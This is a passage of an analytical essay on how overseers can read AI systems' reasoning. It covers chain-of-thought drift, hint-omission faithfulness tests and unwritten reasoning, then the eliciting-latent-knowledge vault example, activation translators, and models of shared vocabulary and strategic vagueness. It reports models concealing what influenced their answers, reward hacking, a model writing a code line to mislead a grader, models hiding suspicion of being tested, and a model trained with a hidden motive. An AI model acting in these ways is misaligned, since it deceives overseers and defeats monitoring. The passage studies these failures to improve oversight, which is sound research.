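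They also prove that whatever limit developers put on drift, a model with a looser limit could earn more reward. They conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance. But this doesn't follow, because their measure counts accuracy itself as drift. Suppose people get a question wrong one time in ten and a model gets it wrong with probability $\delta$. The model's drift on that question is then at least

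$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{1-\delta}+0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{\delta}$$

which is about 1.06 if the model errs once in a million times, and rises without limit as errors get rarer, however plain its English. Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model wrote people's faulty reasoning followed by right answers, its words would have changed their meaning. That's true, but a model could also write only the sound reasoning that some people already write, and their theorem treats that as drift too.

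Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small models, some by reward and some by imitation, five times each way. Other models then read part of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed which answer it was leading to. The last two columns of the table compare how well those readers did with text from rewarded models and from imitators. A negative number means the rewarded models' text was harder to follow.

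| Model | Right answers after imitation | Right answers after reward | Difference for outside readers | Difference for models trained the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

(The differences are areas between two curves, so only their signs and relative sizes matter.)

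Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it tended to invent another question after answering. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after the answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behavior. That would be bad for oversight, since developers most want new behavior on the problems that nobody can solve yet. However, Qwen is the only model in the comparison that could already solve many of the problems, and it may differ from the others for unrelated reasons. A reader might also have failed to guess an answer because the text skipped a step, not because its language had drifted.

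The last column matters to anyone who hopes to use one model to interpret another. Rewarded versions of Llama and Gemma, trained on the same problems, were worse at following one another's text than the imitators were. Each model's writing seems to have changed in a different way.

Of the three failures, a shift in meaning is probably the hardest for an overseer to notice. The invented reviewer could read "this change improves stability" in the agent's chain of thought and see nothing to question. Korbak and colleagues mention altering the chain of thought to see whether the answer changes, a test she could adapt. She could replace "stability" with its ordinary definition and let the agent continue. If its conclusion changed, the word might have meant something else, though the new phrasing alone could also change the conclusion. But she would first have to suspect that word. Monitors would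 also need regular retesting, because a reader's fluency goes out of date when a language changes, as Collins's did.

### Readable text that leaves out the cause

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer by introducing an influence themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and an honest account of its reasoning would mention it.

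Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

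A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their answers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young looked at 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint, and found that in 11.8% of them the models mentioned the hint in neither their reasoning nor their answer.

The percentages depend heavily on who or what decides whether a text "mentions" a hint. *Lie to Me* gives a rate of 35.5% for hints that appeal to consistency, yet *Why Models Know But Don't Say* finds that 72.2% of such cases mention the hint in the chain of thought and not in the answer. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Differences in classification can't easily explain the 50-point gap between the best and worst models, so it seems safe to say that some models leave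 out far more than others.

It is less clear what these tests show about serious misbehavior. A model can follow a hint without long reasoning, so whether it mentions the hint depends on its tendency to think out loud. Korbak and colleagues point out that such tests don't distinguish a model's tendency to reason in writing from its need to do so. A model that fails to mention a hint might still have to write out a complicated plan. But Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, which suggests that training can establish a bad habit that rarely appears in their written reasoning.

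The experimenters could recognise an omission because they had planted the hint, but an overseer doing real work has no known hint to check for. She may become suspicious if the reasoning doesn't support the answer, but if the text gives a plausible reason other than the real one, she has little evidence that anything was left out.

Some kinds of training make omissions more likely. If developers reward short reasoning, a model may learn to skip steps that a reader needs. If they reward reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write such reasoning regardless of how it reaches its answers. Showing chains of thought to the public would let users report problems, but Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend it because companies would then be tempted to train their models to write reasoning that looks safe.

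Companies can also grade a model's written reasoning by accident. OpenAI found that it had done so while training some of its models, and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected how well monitors could read their reasoning. In an outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

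### What readability costs

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, its reasoning switched between English and Chinese and was hard to read. Sullivan and Koller report that a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but harmed performance. This is better evidence than their theorem that making reasoning readable can reduce performance. But bilingual people also mix languages, so the model's mixing may not have involved any change of meaning.

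OpenAI measured a different tradeoff, which it calls a monitorability tax. It trained a series of models that spanned a hundredfold range of pretraining computation. In general, a smaller model that reasoned at length could nearly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. To use the smaller model, the company would have to pay for more computation and accept slightly worse results. OpenAI trained each model only once and tested their ability only in mathematics, science and coding.

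Accepting a slower model in exchange for reasoning that people can follow makes sense when an overseer can say what she gains from it. A hospital or a weapons laboratory might gladly do so. A company racing its competitors has less reason to, especially if its customers never read the chain of thought.

Developers may also be able to train for readability more directly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), summarising their work with two colleagues on *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought $Z$ for being informative about the model's own answer $Y$. Given the question $X$, one can measure this by

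$$I(Z;Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,Z)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty. The quantity is large if reading the reasoning makes the answer much easier to predict, and zero if the reader learns nothing that the question alone didn't show. The team started with three models that other training had made harder to monitor, in one case by compressing their reasoning. Monitoring improved in all three. It also improved on models that nobody had spoiled beforehand.

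This objective targets omissions. In principle, a model could satisfy it by writing in a private code, since a code can be as informative as English to a reader who knows it. The models don't seem to have done this, because the team's monitors improved. But nobody yet knows whether that improvement would last through a long period of further training for reward.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

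All of these methods assume that the model writes down its reasoning. A model may not need to write if it can do more of the work in its internal activity. An overseer would then need tools that read that activity, because even a perfectly honest chain of thought would cover only the part of the work that the model couldn't do without writing.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). According to a Chinese news article on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems, without written working, that were estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could manage only problems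 estimated to take about six minutes.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026) traced the causes of changes in monitorability at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Models that predict text better before any reward training can also reason better without writing, and some design changes add to this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence linking better text prediction to unwritten reasoning. It also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends information through some layers more than once before writing anything. This lets a model reason for longer without writing the reasoning out.

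These findings change the assessment that Korbak and colleagues made in 2025. The first danger they listed was that rewarding models for their answers would make the text drift away from readable English. Yet in December 2025 OpenAI reported that two of its largest reinforcement learning runs had not materially harmed monitoring. The sharper decline since then seems to be due more to unwritten reasoning, which can increase as a side effect of ordinary progress.

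In September, safety researchers said that Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the debate that followed. The change has divided people who once issued the same warning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked companies to measure and report such changes, and he has also warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

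There is still a good case for reading what models write. Forty minutes of a student's work is short compared with the projects that companies now give to AI agents. Claude wrote at great length to find its 3SUM algorithm, and no current model could plausibly have found it without writing out its reasoning. AISI considers monitoring useful when misbehavior would require long reasoning. Many of the most serious dangers, such as a long campaign of sabotage, probably would require it.

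That case gets weaker as models improve. The difficulty of the problems that models can solve without writing out their reasoning rose almost sevenfold between AISI's earlier models and Astra, and each such rise leaves fewer tasks that need written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also warn that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models were poor at controlling what their chains of thought contain, but recent models have become better at it.

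The agent in the invented example could hardly have compared several thousand experiments without writing a lot, so the pattern it found would probably appear somewhere in its notes. But choosing to call that pattern "stability" takes little reasoning, so the agent could do it without writing anything about the choice. If it then used "stability" throughout its notes, the reviewer could read all of them and become more confident in her mistake.

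## Asking a model what it knows: the vault example and trained translators

The agent in the invented example uses the pattern it calls "stability" to predict how models will behave, so it must represent that pattern somewhere in its internal activity, even if its notes never describe it. Ideally, the reviewer could train the agent to report what it represents. In 2021, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, used a story about a diamond to explain why such training might fail.

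### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that runs a high-security vault containing a diamond. Its predictor works out what the vault's camera would show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos they would like. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the video. One of those sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

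The predictor must represent the theft somehow, or it could hardly predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, because the video doesn't reveal it. They consider adding a reporter, which would read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to label with confidence.

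This training might produce a direct translator, which puts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The direct translator finds the diamond's position and gives the human name for that place. The training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that.

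The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond, if a tampered camera always shows a diamond.

| Diamond | Camera | Image | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the vault | Honest | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | Honest | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| In the vault | Tampered with | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | Tampered with | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

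The reporters give different answers only in the last row, which is also the only row that people label wrongly. Suppose people label 100 scenes of each of the other three kinds. Both reporters would match all 300 labels, and more scenes of these kinds would not distinguish them. If people also labelled 100 scenes from the last row, they would wrongly label them "yes". The human simulator would then match all 400 labels and the direct translator only 300, so training would favour the human simulator.

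People could instead ask whether the camera is showing the real room. The reporters would then give different answers in both tampered rows, but people would label both rows incorrectly.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a more general version of this. If a question is about some fact $Y$, an honest agent gives the answer $y$ that maximises

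$$P_{\text{agent}}(Y=y \mid \text{what the agent observes})$$

where the probability comes from the agent's own picture of the world. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer that maximises

$$P(Y=y \mid \text{what the evaluator observes})$$

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that masters the training is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make them in some other situation, the agent may still be a simulator.

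This second result does not give a probability. It also assumes that the training does not favour any agent over others that perform equally well, so it does not rule out methods that favour honest agents for reasons other than performance.

### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues proposed remedies and tried to describe a world in which each would fail. They rejected a remedy if they found even one plausible failure, because they wanted a method that would work however capable the system became.

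One remedy is to have a person run the vault and try to fool other people. She knows what she did, so her labels are right even when onlookers would be wrong. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and she exploits one that the onlookers don't check. A reporter that imitates them now gives wrong answers, but one that imitates an onlooker who checks all hundred could still get every label right. That second reporter would miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

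A second idea is to penalise reporters for using more computation. Simulating a person's reasoning seems to take more computation than looking up something the predictor has already worked out. But translation gets harder as the predictor grows and its concepts become less like ours, while simulating a person may take about the same amount of computation as before. For example, if the predictor represents the world only as atoms, just counting the people in a room could take a long calculation. Christiano and colleagues found this objection less discouraging than the others, because a clever choice of training scenes might still give the direct translator an advantage.

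They also considered improving the people who label the scenes. A search would look for changes to these people's picture of the world that helped them predict the videos, and they would then label difficult scenes using their new understanding. But the best picture for prediction may not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video but might no longer be able to say whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

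The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for new ideas. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds in which the camera shows the same image but the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator must answer the same way in both, so one could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could get the reward while still saying that the diamond is safe in both worlds, by letting some trivial detail in another answer depend on the theft.

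### Where the problem stands

In 2021 the researchers hoped for significant progress within a year, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case was possible. In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues were still making the problem precise, and they offered no solution. They set aside the ontology mismatch by assuming that people and the agent share a language and agree on what there is to ask about. They suggest that without this assumption, it may be hard even to define an honest answer.

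*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under many levels of oversight quality, in the hope that people can later ask it for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. If no real evaluator is ideal, though, the model has to extrapolate, and it could do so wrongly.

The vault question is easier than the reviewer's in one respect, because people already have the word "diamond". Christiano and colleagues deliberately limited themselves to plain questions like this and argued that answers to them might be enough for safety. If they are right, the reviewer may not need a word for the agent's pattern. She could ask whether the new model will behave badly, and an honest reporter would use the pattern to answer, though she would still have to find out whether her reporter was honest.

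### Training a model to read another's activations

Friedl and colleagues' result applies to training that judges an agent only by its behavior, so one way around it is to examine what happens inside the agent. Several teams have trained a second model to translate a language model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal activity, into English.

In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced this task and called it LatentQA. They gave a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained another model to answer questions about those activations, such as what tone the first model was using. They knew the right answers because they had written the instruction into the data.

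It isn't clear how much such translators learn from the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked them for simple facts, such as the currency of a country the target model had just read about. A translator for Llama and an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text each averaged 64% correct.

Li and colleagues then taught a target model about imaginary people with invented countries, foods and sports. Translators scored zero on these facts. When the team instead taught the facts to the translator and not to the target, the LatentQA-trained translator gave the invented answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the topic. Those answers could only have come from the translator. The models were fairly small, but the test clearly shows that a translator can report its own knowledge as the target's.

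In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to make translators more general by varying their training. They trained their oracles on about a million examples, drawn from the LatentQA conversations, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task of guessing up to 20 word fragments that came before or after a stretch of activations.

The team tested the oracles on 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. When asked for the word, the oracle got it right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. The word never appeared in the text, so the oracle couldn't have found it just by reconstructing what the model had read. This partly answers Li and colleagues, because it shows that some information does come from the activations.

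But the oracle failed 79% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess wrongly and will answer even when they have little evidence, because they aren't trained to express doubt. They also warn that models with one planted secret are simpler than those companies release.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds faults in the LatentQA data and the guessing task. It recommends better conversations and activations from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task that needs no labelled answers.

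### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Anthropic has developed one such task. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The verbaliser reads an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces its best guess at the activation, $R(z)$. Training rewards them for making the error

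$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. If the description leaves out something that matters to the activation, the reconstructor should do worse.

The verbaliser and reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. They couldn't do their jobs at first, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The researchers trained both models on these guesses before starting the reward training. By the end, the reconstructor could recover 60–80% of the variation in activations.

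To check whether the two models had developed a private code, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of what it used was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also tested whether a description reflected something that affected the model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended "grab it", and the description mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the second line. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference between them. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

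Several findings came from real audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code claiming it hadn't used one. The descriptions presented that line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about misleading one.

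The tool also picked up signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if the tool's description of any point mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. Only two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. Nobody can observe what the model believes, but the share of flagged transcripts generally changed as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

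The most demanding check used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. It had been trained on fake documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, which grade answers during training, and it had learned to exploit those biases and hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the documents, reward models gave such recipes higher scores. AI auditors with the translator could discover the motive without seeing any training data.

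### How often the translators invent

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean history, a description might name a king or a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text.

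Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in the translators Anthropic had released for open models, in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. An AI judge split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text the model had read. Lek and colleagues also trained their own translators, some by Anthropic's method and some by a new one, Flow-NLA. The table gives the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

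| Target model | Anthropic's translator | Retrained by the same method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

These descriptions still carry a lot of information. Another model, given only a description from one of Anthropic's translators, picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A false detail can help with this task and with rebuilding an activation. If the passage is about a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king from that dynasty still helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation.

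Lek and colleagues found that the share of unsupported claims rose during reward training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed about level in their translators for Claude. Both could be right, because the teams studied different models and used different judges. In either case, reward training can't be the main source of unsupported claims. Their share rose by at most about 11 percentage points in Lek and colleagues' experiments, so well over half the claims must have been unsupported before reward training began.

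Flow-NLA addresses a weakness in the reward. If an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability, the description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four, so a reconstructor that has to give one best guess gains nothing from the description. The verbaliser may score higher by guessing a single direction. Flow-NLA instead rewards descriptions for narrowing the range of possible activations. Its translators invent less, but they still invent most of the time.

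All these figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. An overseer would use the translators to learn what a model is thinking, and nobody knows how often they are wrong about that.

### Whether translators escape the vault

An activation oracle, like the reporter in the vault example, learns mainly from questions whose answers are already known. It could answer them all correctly either by reading what the target model represents or by recovering the text from the activations and answering as any reader of that text would. The second strategy is close to the human simulator's, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that LatentQA translators often do something like it.

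Anthropic's method does better here. Suppose the predictor in the vault example has one activation for a safe diamond and another for a theft that the camera doesn't show. If the verbaliser describes both as "a diamond on a pedestal", the reconstructor can't accurately rebuild both activations from the same description, so both models get less reward than if the descriptions differed. The training therefore has the same aim as the contest proposal about pairs of worlds, but nobody has to find the pairs.

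It has the same weakness, because the descriptions can differ without being true. The verbaliser could write "a quiet room" after a theft and "a bright room" otherwise, and the reconstructor could learn what each phrase stood for. Rewording wouldn't expose this, because "a silent room" or its French equivalent would work just as well. But Anthropic penalises the verbaliser for straying from the style it started with, which makes such a substitution unlikely. A smaller shift in meaning seems more likely where English has no exact word, because the verbaliser has to write something and the nearest familiar concept may be enough to recover most of the activation.

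Reconstruction error is not a reliable sign that this has happened. The reconstructor already misses 20–40% of the variation, and the error measures how much of an activation is missing, not how much the missing part matters. A pattern that would make an overseer refuse a proposal could account for a tiny part of the activation, so leaving it out would barely increase the error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the verbaliser, answer some of these worries. Nobody asks the verbaliser a question, so it has no hint about what answer would be welcome. By contrast, one of the oracles they trained explained a model's reply about electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names. They also argue that the verbaliser may describe a dishonest model honestly, because it is rewarded for describing the activation fully. They advise using the descriptions to form hypotheses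 and confirming those hypotheses by other means, as they did with the Russian answers. This advice is sensible for anything an overseer can check independently, but the descriptions would be most valuable to her for things she can't check.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some information into words, and that they don't know whether their method would detect it. They say this doesn't appear to have been a barrier in their audits so far. That is limited reassurance, because if an audit missed a problem for this reason, its results would look the same as if there were no problem.

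The researchers noticed two failures only because they had another source of information. In a test designed to tempt Opus 4.6 into blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but descriptions of the activations right beside those words didn't mention the suspicion. In the audit of the hidden motive, descriptions from translators trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the idea that connected them. The researchers knew about that idea because they had planted it.

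Even in that audit, the idea already had a name, because the model had learned about it from English documents. Its translator started as a copy of the same model, so it began with what the model had learned from those documents. A translator copied from the reviewer's agent would also start with whatever the agent had learned, but it would not have learned a word for the pattern from any document.

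## Why a shared vocabulary merges distinctions: two models

A translator with no word for a pattern has to use the nearest word it has. Two simple mathematical models give different reasons why distinctions are lost this way. In the first, there are too few words, so some states of the world have to share a name. In the second, the speaker has unlimited words but also a reason to be vague. Adding words helps in the first model but not in the second, because it doesn't change the speaker's motives.

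### Vocabulary as compression

People can tell apart far more colours than they have names for. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, studied how speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies, and of American English, named the same 330 colour chips. They describe each language as a compromise between simplicity and accuracy. If $M$ is the shade a speaker has in mind, $W$ the word she picks and $Y$ the colour she wants the listener to think of, the best vocabulary makes this quantity as small as possible:

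$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(Y;W)$$

Here $I$ measures how much information one thing gives about another. The left-hand term grows as the words divide the shades more finely, and the right-hand term grows as they give the listener more information. $\beta$ sets how much accuracy counts. If it is 1 or less, one word covering all colours is best, and as it rises, more words become worth having.

All the languages came close to the best possible compromise. On languages left out of part of the fitting, the average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an older theory that measures complexity by counting colour words. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* replicated the result and found that real languages lean towards the simpler end. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) had neural networks play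 a colour-discrimination game, and the networks developed similarly efficient names. This efficiency depended on the networks using discrete symbols, like words, so it doesn't seem to come from human biology. We should therefore expect some of the same pressure on any vocabulary that people and AI systems share.

Zaslavsky and colleagues used the naming data to estimate how often people need to mention each colour, and applied one estimate to all the languages. The languages are therefore efficient for needs that the researchers inferred. The formula also leaves out the consequences of a listener getting a colour wrong, so a rare shade that marked a deadly mushroom would get no extra weight.

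### A rare danger without its own word

Suppose an AI system reports one of three states to its overseer, but they share only two words. State A is routine and has probability 0.70, state B is unusual but harmless and has probability 0.29, and state D is dangerous and has probability 0.01. The overseer knows which states each word covers and chooses the response with the lowest expected loss.

| States that share a word | Expected cost if every mistake costs 1 | Expected cost if missing D costs 100 and a false alarm costs 5 |
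|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| B and D | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| A and B | 0.29 | 0.29 |

If every mistake has a loss of 1, D should share a word, because the overseer will then be wrong only when D occurs. If D has its own word, A and B must share one, and she will be wrong whenever B occurs. With the higher losses, D should have its own word instead. If D shares a word with B, she still does best to treat that word as meaning B, even though she knows it might mean danger. Treating every "B or D" as an alarm would give an expected loss of 0.29 × 5 = 1.45, compared with 1.00 from missing D.

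A vocabulary that grows out of routine work will therefore tend to lose its word for D unless somebody explicitly weights danger. Choosing words by how much information they convey doesn't help, because a word for A and another for everything else convey 0.88 bits per report on average, while a word for D and another for everything else convey only 0.08.

With these probabilities, a separate word for D is worthwhile only if missing D is weighted more than 29 times as heavily as an ordinary mistake. Whether people keep the word also depends on how often they think D occurs. If they thought it happened one time in 400, the expected loss from sharing a word would seem to be only 0.25, and they would drop the separate word.

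If the penalty for a false alarm were less than 1, it would be best for B and D to share a word and the overseer to investigate every time she heard it. But she would then investigate 30% of all reports, and only one in 30 of those would be dangerous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that too many alarms tire a reviewer, so sending her more can make the outcome less safe. That conclusion comes from a model, not a study of reviewers, but it suggests that the penalty for each false alarm rises with their number.

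### Words inside organisations

Economists have found a similar tendency in the technical languages of firms. In *Codes in Organizations* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2005), a salesman describes clients to an engineer using a vocabulary of fixed size, and the engineer has to search longer when a word covers more kinds of client. The best code uses broad words for the rarer kinds, so that long searches are less frequent. Sobel (2016), in *Broad Terms and Organizational Codes*, analysed a different model in which efficient codes need not follow this pattern.

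Crémer and his colleagues also show that extra words save less when a few events account for most cases. In many workplaces that use AI systems, most reports are probably routine, so a few words cover them well and people have little everyday reason to add more.

An engineer who deals with two salesmen should use one code for both, designed for the average of their clients:

$$f_x=\frac{m_A f_x^A+m_B f_x^B}{m_A+m_B}$$

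where $f_x^A$ is how often salesman A meets clients of kind $x$, and $m_A$ is how many clients he has. By the same formula, an overseer's vocabulary would suit her busiest AI system. If one system sends 50 of her 1,000 daily reports and a tenth of those concern some danger, that danger makes up only 0.5% of what she reads. A small system with unusual risks may therefore need words of its own, even at some cost in convenience.

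Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, distinguish how much words convey from how useful they are. In their example, a passenger has two words for telling an inattentive driver where the steering wheel is pointing. The most informative pair splits the possible angles in half, such as "left" and "right", but the most useful pair for staying on the road is "straight" and "veering". The narrower the safe range of angles, the less the useful pair conveys about the wheel's angle overall.

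But "left" and "right" would be more useful at the next junction. In simulations, Tucker and colleagues found that AI agents learned faster and handled new situations better when training also rewarded informative words. So an overseer's vocabulary shouldn't cover only known dangers, because she will also need words general enough to describe new ones.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies a related idea to the feedback people give AI systems in training. People turn their values into judgements and their judgements into feedback, and each step can carry only so much information. If the feedback has to identify one of $M$ possible targets and carries at most $C$ bits, the chance of error is at least

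$$1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}$$

With 1,024 targets and 4 bits, that is one half. More labels cannot reduce it, because the system in this model decides each case from one piece of feedback about that case. A follow-up question might help if the person's first answer left out part of her judgement. Information here flows from people to the system, but the same calculation applies to an overseer who reads a one-word report.

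### Testing words on rare cases

An ordinary test would favour the vocabulary that drops D. On routine reports, an overseer using it would respond correctly 99% of the time, compared with 71% if D had its own word. A random sample of 100 reports would have about a 37% chance of containing no D. Even on a test with equal numbers of A, B and D, the vocabularies would tie at two-thirds correct.

The people designing the vocabulary therefore have to collect or stage dangerous cases and look at the score on those cases alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly says that a limited amount of oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but can miss serious harm from rare failures.

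### When the speaker gains from being vague

All of this assumes the speaker is honest. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker and listener want different things.

Let $\omega$ be how safe a proposed change is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. An AI agent knows $\omega$, but its overseer doesn't. The overseer chooses a response $a$ and wants it to equal $\omega$, while the agent wants it to equal $\omega+b$. Each loses the square of the distance between $a$ and their preferred value.

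The agent can't credibly state the exact number. If she believed what it said, the agent would add $b$ to the number, and if she subtracted $b$ to correct for this, the agent would add more. Broad bands can still be credible, because claiming the next band up would move her response further than the agent wants.

Suppose she responds to each band by choosing its midpoint. At the cut point $t$ between two bands, the agent must be equally happy with either, so its ideal response, $t+b$, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower band has length $\ell$ and the upper one $\ell'$, then

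$$t+b=\frac{(t-\ell/2)+(t+\ell'/2)}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \ell'=\ell+4b$$

Each band is therefore $4b$ longer than the one below. If there are $N$ bands and the lowest has length $\ell_1$, they fill the scale when

$$N\ell_1+2N(N-1)b=1$$

Since $\ell_1$ has to be positive, the largest possible number of bands is the largest $N$ for which $2N(N-1)b<1$.

| Difference in aims, $b$ | Most messages the overseer can distinguish |
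|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

For $b=0.05$, the lowest band has length $(1-0.6)/3=0.133$ and the others have lengths 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut points are 0.133 and 0.467. However much the agent writes, the overseer can learn only which of these three bands the change falls in. The lowest is the narrowest because an agent that wants to look safe is more believable when it admits a problem. The highest covers more than half the scale, so if the overseer should approve only changes above 0.8, she can't identify them from the agent's reports.

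The vagueness hurts both sides. The overseer's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she heard nothing. The agent's average loss is 0.018, but it would be 0.0025 if the agent could state the exact truth and be believed. The agent would therefore gain by committing in advance to tell the truth, but once it knew $\omega$ it would want to exaggerate. These figures describe the best case, since outcomes with fewer bands, or with messages that convey nothing, are also stable. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

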